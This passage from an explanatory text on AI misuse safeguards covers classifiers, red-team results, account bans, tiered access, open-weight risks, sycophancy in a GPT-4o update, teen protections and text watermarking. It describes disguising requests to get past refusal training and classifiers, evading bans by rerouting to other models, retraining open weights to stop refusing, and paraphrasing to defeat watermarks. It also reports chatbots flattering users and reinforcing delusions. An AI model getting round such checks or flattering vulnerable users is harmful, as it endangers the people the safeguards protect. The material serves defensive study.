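The method works best when the request itself reveals the harm. In one surveillance operation, Claude declined several requests to help with covert interrogation and to create fake personas on a large scale. But it replied in character to the dating studio in practically every conversation that Anthropic sampled. Each reply was ordinary flirtation, and the fraud lay in the apps. If Dr Tilbrook's former partner asks for a news report about a doctor's guilty plea without saying that the plea never happened, the harm is also hard to see from his request, because a local reporter could send the same one about a real case.

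Attackers can also disguise a request that the model would otherwise refuse. In February 2025, Anthropic published results from an automated test with 10,000 prompts built to defeat refusal training. A version of Claude protected only by that training blocked just 14% of them. It would have blocked a far larger share of plain requests, but people who intend harm can learn to disguise theirs.

### Safety classifiers

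In the same test, Anthropic added safety classifiers around the model as a second layer of protection, and the system blocked more than 95% of the prompts. A safety classifier is a separate model that scores requests or outputs as harmful or harmless, so an attacker has to defeat both models at once.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained their classifiers on those examples. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. They also increased computation by 23%.

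*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that uses less computing power and refuses fewer requests. The researchers first found weaknesses in the original system, which judged requests and answers separately. Their new classifier reads each answer together with the question. They then added a first check that uses little computing power and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more demanding one.

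Paid participants tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
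| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheap check, then expensive check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer designs had about half the rate of vulnerabilities, though the comparison rests on small numbers. In the final system, the first check uses the model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that did not affect users. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that made the system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. It could still be broken, as experts outside the paid programme had defeated the preceding two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

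Disguising a request can get an attacker past the classifier but also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two methods of disguise to a difficult science test on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. Its score fell to 49% with one method and 32% with the other. Since the drop depended on the method, however, someone may find a disguise that lowers the score less.

### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

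When malicious requests are very rare, most of the requests a classifier flags can be harmless, even if its false positive rate is a fraction of one percent. Suppose that a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of flagged requests are malicious.

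Now suppose every flagged request goes through a second check, which keeps 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 malicious and 100 harmless requests remain.

| Stage | Malicious requests | Harmless requests | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| After the second check | about 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

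If the product blocked every request flagged by the first check, it would turn away 10,000 honest requests to stop 95 malicious ones. With the second check, it would turn away only about 100 honest requests but miss five more malicious ones. Reviewers could also read 190 conversations far more easily than 10,000.

The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If it were a copy of the first, it would keep all 10,000 false positives. Combining unlike methods therefore helps, as Cunningham and colleagues did by pairing a separate classifier with readings from inside the model.

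The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common misuse is. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were malicious, the first check alone would flag 9,500 malicious and 9,990 harmless requests, so about 49% of the flags would be correct. A developer should therefore expect a smaller share of correct flags for a rare danger, such as biological weapons, than for a common one, such as fraud, even if both classifiers have the same error rates.

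The example treats requests as separate events, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 14 attempts has a 51% chance of at least one success. The attacker would also leave about 13 flags, which are useful to anyone who looks at the whole account.

### Monitoring accounts and banning users

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company responds to misuse. Detection software, staff or outside partners flag suspicious activity. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who they were. The company bans the accounts and uses its findings to improve other safeguards.

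One flagged request is a poor reason to ban a user. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an honest person who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Thirteen flags in 14 requests are much stronger evidence of misuse. Investigators can also see patterns across requests. For example, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods for defence customers despite trade controls. Each request for a price, a supplier or a tender document looked like office work, and the purpose was clear only when the requests were read together.

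Account bans tend to interrupt misuse rather than end it. In May 2026, Anthropic shut down accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days. It then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would probably refuse went to more permissive models from other companies.

Developers can limit this movement by sharing what they know. OpenAI's tip about a returning user led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, and Anthropic told other developers how the dating studio was using their models. This cooperation works only if companies monitor their users and keep enough data to investigate, but the covert platform sent much of its traffic through a service that stored no content.

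### Different access for different users

Some questions have answers that many people would use for good and a few would use to cause harm. Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, work that can lead to painkillers as well as weapons. Its biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices from obtaining known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier that can't detect a user's intent cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm.

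Tiered access also uses information about the user. For example, Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations and offers everyone else the more restricted Fable 5.2. It has a similar arrangement for security work done with its most capable models. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic blocks plainly prohibited activity, such as developing software for extortion, but uses a verification programme for riskier requests that defenders might also make.

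The public tier can then have broader restrictions, because professionals have another way to get access. Broad restrictions still affect many people. The safeguards on the June 2026 version of Fable were triggered in up to 5% of sessions, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' weapons classifier flagged 0.05% of traffic. These figures are not directly comparable, because one counts sessions and the other traffic. The classifier also had a much easier task, since it only had to pick out a narrow set of weapons questions, while Fable's safeguards had to cover most of advanced biology.

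There is some evidence that the restrictions work. A researcher planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals ended up using only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the help these models gave was mostly clerical. In its 2026 cases, it found only one misuse of Fable or Mythos, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This record is short, though, because Fable had been available for less than three months when the period ended.

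Verification is also imperfect because a respectable employer does not guarantee a harmless purpose. Several of Anthropic's biology cases involved working scientists at credible institutions, and the company does not claim that they meant harm. It points to the Soviet biological weapons programme, in which most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive science. Checks on institutions would probably have approved many of them. Tiered access therefore still needs monitoring after approval.

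### Defences outside the AI system

Once a fake report or image exists, safeguards in the chatbot cannot help, and other people have to limit the damage. The finance worker's employer could have required a call back to a known telephone number before any large transfer, which works against both human and machine impostors. Banks can delay suspicious payments, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders and customers.

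Platforms and app stores are often better placed than the AI developer to see the whole scheme. The dating studio had designed its apps to look harmless during review by Apple and Google, so Anthropic gave both companies the details. For intimate images, fast removal may matter more to the victim than knowing which model made them. Labels and watermarks can help platforms recognise some fakes, but an intimate image still humiliates the person in it even if it is labelled.

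Marchal and colleagues recommend teaching people about manipulation techniques before they encounter them, because many deceptions exploit people's trust rather than a flaw in the model. This seems more promising for investment scams than for defamation. A potential scam victim can learn to be suspicious, but Dr Tilbrook's own caution does not protect her if her neighbours believe the report.

### What changes with open-weight models

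Users can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot enforce account bans, identity checks or tiered access. They can also leave out any classifier that the developer supplies. The effects of refusal training are stored in the model's parameters, but users can modify these to train the model to stop refusing, often with little data and computing power.

Attackers already combine hosted models with models they run themselves. One China-based user developing software for attacks on air defences used Claude alongside a model on an internal network. Anthropic also warns that some developers train their models on Claude's answers without permission, and that its safeguards do not carry over to the copies. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but a model can indeed learn skills from another model's answers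 without learning when to refuse.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining, with no noticeable loss of other abilities.

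Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool might supply what the training data lacked. They were also small by current standards, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts. Filtering suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge, but it does little against fraud or fake news reports, because a developer can't remove the ability to write a persuasive email and still have a useful chatbot.

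Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. If someone finds a way round the safeguards on a hosted model, the developer can change the classifier for every user that day. But the developer cannot recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded, so an attack discovered a year later will work on all of them. Tests before release therefore have to assume that users will remove the safeguards.

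Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for misuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and it added little to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. These results supported the decision to release gpt-oss. However, the test used only the training methods and tools available at the time, and the model's parameters will remain available to people with better methods and tools.

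## Harmful output without a malicious user

The frightened man who asked the hospital's chatbot about his heart tablets was sincere, and the reply that the choice was his may have contained no factual error. A cardiologist could safely say the same to a patient whose tablets were optional. The reply was dangerous here because of who read it and what he was likely to do next.

Harmful output can also be false, as dangerous medical advice often is. But neither making every sentence true nor banning every malicious user would eliminate harmful output.

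### Abuse, bad advice and flattery

Some harmful output insults or stereotypes a group. NIST reported in 2024 that image generators asked for chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges showed too few women, people from racial minorities and people with disabilities. The generators also had difficulty avoiding stereotypes even when the prompt asked them to. The harm comes from thousands of similar pictures, although no single picture of a male judge is false. It affects people who may never have used the software.

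Other harmful output is advice that is dangerous to the person who receives it. Accurate advice on losing weight quickly might suit one adult but harm a teenager with an eating disorder.

A chatbot may also encourage self-harm or delusions. Fortune (2025) reported seven lawsuits filed in California that November on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The lawsuits claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions, even people with no earlier mental health problems.

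Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean flattery by a model, including both praise and agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded messages through their porch lights, and it congratulates him on noticing the pattern. This differs from a fact invented by the model because the false belief came from him. The same model might correctly explain that porch lights carry no messages if somebody else asked a neutral question.

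OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (Dataconomy, 2025). A similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These figures do not establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people would have felt the same without it. But with this many users at risk, even rare failures matter. If 1% of those showing signs of suicidal planning or intent received a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

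### How NIST and Gu divide the subject

NIST's entry "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" covers material that incites, threatens or radicalises, recommendations to self-harm or break the law, and the difficulty of controlling the public's exposure to hateful or stereotyping content. It therefore includes both a threatening speech written at a propagandist's request and a recommendation to self-harm given to a distressed person. The entry also discusses jailbreaking, which means deliberately wording a prompt to get round a system's restrictions.

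Gu distinguishes toxic content from compliance with harmful instructions, such as a request for bomb-making details with extra text added to defeat the safeguards. For toxic content, Gu mentions filtering the training data and training the model further, while research on harmful instructions concentrates on finding and blocking hostile prompts.

Gu's division is more useful to a developer choosing a remedy because it separates cases by whether anyone was trying to obtain the harmful text. NIST's entry better covers the reply to the frightened man, which recommended something dangerous but was polite and unbiased, so a test for toxic language would not flag it. Neither scheme has an obvious place for flattery, though NIST comes closest in its separate entry on human-AI configuration.

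### Where harmful replies come from

One cause is the training data, which includes web forums where people insult each other and repeat stereotypes. A model that learns to predict this text also learns to produce the insults and stereotypes. NIST names training data as a possible source of bias.

Preference training can reduce abusive output but encourage flattery. Most raters dislike insults, so the model learns to avoid them. Many people also like to hear that they are right, so if agreeing with them earns higher scores, the model learns to agree.

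The conversation itself can be a third cause, because a model's reply depends on all the text before it. If a chatbot has spent 80 messages sympathising with a man's theory about his neighbours, further sympathy fits the conversation better than sudden disagreement. TechBriefly (2025) reported that OpenAI had found its safeguards worked less well in long conversations. The danger can also be hard to see in any one message, since OpenAI notes that signs of risk may be subtle and spread across many otherwise ordinary messages.

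### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering update

The best-documented case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

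OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose that an honest reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The weights below are the thumbs signal's share of the total reward.

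| Weight on thumbs signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training still favours honesty at a weight of 20% but favours flattery at 30%, although neither signal's score for either reply has changed. A developer that had tested only the lower weight would have had little warning of this switch.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs signal therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

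The update scored well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. Users' approval was especially weak evidence here, since people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health.

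After the withdrawal, OpenAI added a check for sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block releases over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when user tests looked good. It also admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### Filtering data and changing rewards

A developer can remove abusive text before pretraining. This works well for slurs and threats, which software can often recognise from the words alone. It works much less well for flattery, because a sentence like "You're right to trust yourself" is good advice in one conversation and dangerous in another. Removing every such sentence would also remove a lot of ordinary kindness from the training data.

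Preference training can correct some of what remains, though it did not reliably reduce toxicity or bias in the InstructGPT tests. It can also create a new problem if it rewards what users like in the moment, as happened with GPT-4o. One answer is to have trained raters, perhaps clinicians, judge replies to people in distress, because a user who wants agreement is a poor judge of the reply.

### Training on how to answer

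Refusal training teaches a model whether to answer, but both choices are bad for the frightened man. If the model agrees with him, he may stop taking his tablets, and if it flatly refuses to answer, he is left alone with the idea. A better reply would take his side effects seriously, warn him not to stop the tablets without speaking to the clinic, ask whether he is thinking of harming himself, and tell him how to reach someone that day.

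*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes training aimed at this kind of answer. The reward depends on the model's output rather than a guess about the user's intent. It penalises unsafe answers by severity and gives credit for direct help and for indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer option. In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, the method made answers more helpful and the remaining failures less severe. The reported safety gains were on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, so they are only indirect evidence about people in distress.

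*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. The model still refuses, but the method steers it to give an explanation and a constructive alternative. This keeps a clear boundary for requests that no answer could make safe. It would help the frightened man less, since he needs to talk about his tablets and has asked for nothing that a model should refuse.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 experts in psychiatry, psychology and medicine took part, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI then ran automated tests of how often replies followed its rules for such conversations. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the results:

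| Subject | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the model to follow them and ran the tests. The scores measure how closely the model followed those rules, not whether users were better off afterwards.

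OpenAI also said that the update had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. That leaves 20% to 35% of the earlier failures, which could be a very small share of all responses. heise's *ChatGPT* wrongly took the claim to mean that more than 20% of all responses still fell short. The scores in the table imply cuts of 61% to 94%, so the two sets of figures probably come from different samples of conversations.

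### Crisis referral and long conversations

A chatbot can also direct a person to human help. In September 2025, OpenAI was making it easier for users to reach emergency services and planned to let them add trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It had also begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason longer before answering. The October update expanded access to crisis hotlines and added break reminders during long sessions.

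OpenAI may tell the police if its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but in 2025 it wrote that it was not doing this for self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. A user at risk of self-harm who ignores a hotline number may therefore get no further help unless a trusted contact or parent learns of the danger.

Long conversations need separate tests, because a model that scores well on single replies can still often go wrong somewhere in a long exchange. Suppose each reply has a 99% chance of being appropriate and errors are independent. The chance of at least one inappropriate reply in 50 is then 39%, and it is higher if safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on.

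OpenAI said the October version of GPT-5 kept its safeguards better in long conversations, TechBriefly reported. OpenAI was also adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. It has since developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time, starting with self-harm and harm to others. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests they do little damage to ordinary chats. OpenAI still calls the underlying problem a difficult, long-term challenge.

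### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a system for estimating users' ages in January 2026. On 18 August 2026, it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings, instructions and safety classifiers for users who are, or seem to be, 13 to 17. Parents can link their own account and receive an alert in some dangerous situations. The model is supposed to avoid romantic language, emotional dependence and any suggestion that it has feelings.

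The most detailed outside test comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of Common Sense Media, a US group that advocates for children's safety online. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The researchers tried more than 4,000 prompts, running the same ones before and after the launch.

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the researchers thought were needed. It also fell below their 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms they tested. Some protections had weakened since the launch. Accounts that testers registered as adult never switched to the teenage version, even when the user claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

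Other protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that its answers in crises were generally shorter and better in substance. But when a tester told ChatGPT that friends thought the tester talked to it too much, its reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me." A lonely 14-year-old could take that as a reason to keep talking to it, even though the sentence is neither false nor abusive and an adult might find it merely friendly.

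The finding on parental alerts is the most disputed. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. OpenAI told NPR that the link between two accounts needs several hours to take effect and that the researchers had not waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and had still triggered no alerts.

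OpenAI's objection could explain some of the missing alerts but not the missed referrals, which depend on what ChatGPT wrote to the teenager. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies. Any bias from that funding would more likely have made its verdict less critical.

Age protections also depend on software that can recognise what is risky for a child. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) tested three versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on 65 unsafe and 65 safe requests that a student might make. The classifiers caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe ones. More than half of the unsafe requests concerned cheating, and a small language model wrote all of them, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifiers catch requests about self-harm.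 But it shows that a classifier built for overt dangers can miss requests whose risk depends on the user's age and situation.

### The lawsuits by eight US states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which won users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

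Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition refers to private lawsuits, including one by parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe before he died from taking it. The suits also cover AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, a separate kind of failure.

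The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law, so much of their case concerns what the company told the public about safety. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of AI that can improve itself, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack. It said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens.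 The states respond that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

Florida had brought the first such state lawsuit in June. 42 attorneys general had earlier written to companies besides OpenAI, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, to demand better safeguards and testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

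### Disputes over where to draw the line

Part of the disagreement is about how much harm is acceptable. Opsahl reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird rejected this on behalf of the states. Even people who accept Altman's principle could object that some people may get the benefits while others are harmed, and that children are poorly placed to consent to the risk.

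Acceptable behaviour also varies between cultures. Blunt disagreement can seem honest to one user and insulting to another. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users in every culture. Letting people choose a personality would help with matters of taste, but the man with the theory about porch lights might choose the most agreeable one.

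NIST warns that models may work less well in some dialects and in languages other than English, so a safeguard tested mainly in English could fail in another language or dialect without the developer noticing. It is unclear when such a gap in quality counts as a harm. If a chatbot gives excellent advice in English and mediocre advice in Yoruba, Yoruba speakers are worse off than English speakers but perhaps better off than with no chatbot. NIST avoids this question by choosing examples in which the AI system leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it.

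Safeguards can also harm people they wrongly flag. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, and wrongly flags 1% of ChatGPT's other users. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so only one flag in eight would be right. Showing a hotline number would do the 8 million very little harm. Ending the conversation, calling the police or alerting a parent could do many of them real harm, especially teenagers whose parents are the cause of their distress. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for offering help and a much higher one for telling somebody else.

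The same trade-off applies to keeping teenagers off ChatGPT altogether, which the Youth AI Safety Institute wants until OpenAI can offer a safe product. The institute's evidence of missed referrals is a good reason to worry, but its tests compared ChatGPT with a standard of good care, not with what distressed teenagers would do without it. Some would talk to a parent or a counsellor, but others might register as adults, use a chatbot with fewer protections, or tell nobody.

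## Marking and detecting AI-generated content

Better training, refusals and account bans cannot show where the screenshot about Dr Tilbrook came from. The company that runs a generator can attach a signed record to each file (content credentials) or hide a statistical pattern in the content itself (a watermark). If it did neither, a reader can still try a detector, software that looks for traces typical of machine-made content, but detectors make more mistakes than credentials or watermarks.

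### A signed record attached to the file

Content credentials usually follow C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Suppose the hospital uses an image generator to make a picture of its new heart clinic. The generator writes a short list of statements, such as which tool made the picture and when. It then computes a hash of the picture, a number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs the statements and the hash with a secret key that only the company behind the generator holds. If someone later crops the picture in editing software that supports the standard, that software adds a second signed record that refers to the first.

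A checking program recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the signed one. It then tests the signature with the company's public key and checks whether a recognised body has certified that key. If all three checks pass, the reader knows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since.

A valid signature does not make the signed statements true. Someone could display a fake photograph on a screen and photograph the screen with a camera that signs its pictures, and the new file would have a valid record of a real exposure.

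The record may also omit who asked for the picture. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the credentials on files made with Claude state only that Claude was involved. If such a picture defamed Dr Tilbrook, she would learn which company to contact but not who had requested it.

A fuller record would help her more but could expose other people. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, objected that a draft of the European Union's code of practice had no explicit privacy guidance for signed metadata, although lawyers disagree about which metadata count as personal. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) encourages companies to record the system, provider, time and type of edit. It asks them to leave out privacy-sensitive details unless they are strictly necessary or a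 user requests them.

The biggest weakness of content credentials is that they are easy to lose. The record is stored alongside the picture, so taking a screenshot, changing the format or saving the file again can remove it. Plain text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata. Bontcheva and colleagues conclude that no single marking technique is enough for most content that can spread online, and in their code they ask for a watermark as well as a signed record.

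### A pattern hidden in the words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for watermarking generated text. Before the model picks a token, software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a marked list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and an unmarked list. The software raises the scores of the marked tokens, picks one token from the whole vocabulary, and makes a new split for the next position.

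The effect depends on how predictable the next word is. Suppose the software multiplies the odds of marked words by 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is marked, the marked word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if an unmarked word has a probability of 99.9%, that falls only to about 99.3%, even if every alternative is marked. The pattern therefore forms mainly where several words would fit, and marking rarely changes a word where only one is correct.

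Checking a text requires the key but not the model. The checker recreates the list for each position and counts how many tokens, G, are on it. In a text of T tokens by someone who has never seen the lists, about γT will be there by chance. The test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text, so z measures how many standard deviations the count is above chance.

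In an unmarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, about 100 tokens would be on the marked list by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the checker finds 140, z is about 5.7, and only about one unmarked text in 130 million would score that high. If someone then rewrites the text and the count falls to 112, z is about 1.7. Roughly one unmarked text in 20 would score that high, so the count is no longer strong evidence that the text was marked. Rewriting works well because replacing a word can affect two positions. The new word may not be on the marked list for its position, and it changes the list for the word after it.

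A longer text can survive the same rewriting:

| Tokens in the text | z with 70% on the marked list | z with 56% on the marked list |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,200 | 13.9 | 4.2 |

With a threshold of z = 4, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues use in their examples, about one unmarked text in 32,000 would be wrongly flagged as marked. The 50-token text falls short of that threshold even before editing, while the 1,200-token text still exceeds it after rewriting. These figures assume each token is an independent trial. A text that repeats one phrase many times breaks this assumption, so a careful checker counts each repeated sequence once.

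A text watermark can survive a screenshot, because anyone who retypes the words reproduces the pattern. For Dr Tilbrook, the problem is that a paragraph about a guilty plea might have only 60 words, which is too few to detect a watermark reliably.

### SynthID and the watermark in Claude

Raising the scores of some words changes the model's choices, which could make the writing worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes how Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids this with tournament sampling. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's probabilities and pairs them off. A keyed function gives each candidate a random score, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair goes through to the next round.

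Suppose each score is either 0 or 1 and a single round compares two different words. The winner scores 1 in three cases out of four, compared with one in two for unmarked text, so a checker with the key can test whether the scores in a long passage are too high. The key favours different words in different places. Averaged over many keys, each word keeps the probability the model gave it.

Google tested whether watermarking affects the quality of answers by sending watermarked answers to some users of its chatbot Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues analysed feedback on nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters comparing the two side by side saw no difference in quality either. These tests are good evidence that the watermark does not bother readers, but they do not measure how well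 it survives deliberate rewriting. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that editing and paraphrasing weaken it.

Google also has a version of SynthID for images, which places the pattern in the pixels, where it can survive changes that strip metadata. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal et al., 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with it. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's SynthID partners.

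Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would use a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. Some critics argued that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the code's threshold of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) came out of discussions with major developers (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

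Anthropic is fairly open about the method's limits. Its watermark is sparse in computer code and factual passages, where few words could replace the right one. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a human text, it may change too few words for the watermark to register. If it translates the text, it chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the watermark. For example, if Dr Tilbrook wrote a true account in Spanish of her career and had Claude translate it, a checker would correctly find that Claude was involved, although every fact came from her.

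### What a missing mark can mean

Text may be machine-made even if a checker finds no watermark. It may be too short for a watermark to be detected, or someone may have rewritten it. Another company's model may have produced it, with a different key or no watermark. Someone may also have run an open-weight model themselves. The software that picks the tokens applies the watermarks described above, so a person who controls that software can leave them out.

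A watermark's reliability can also depend on the model's settings. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for 19 models, including several released before the EU's rules took effect. For six of the older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a software developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

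Dr Tilbrook would also struggle to get a text checked. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool for content credentials, but its watermark detector was still in private preview in early December 2026. Anthropic limited access to bodies such as regulators, news organisations, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and some companies that have to check their own output. She would have to persuade one of them to run the test. The EU code allows such limits for text because a weak result could mislead the public.

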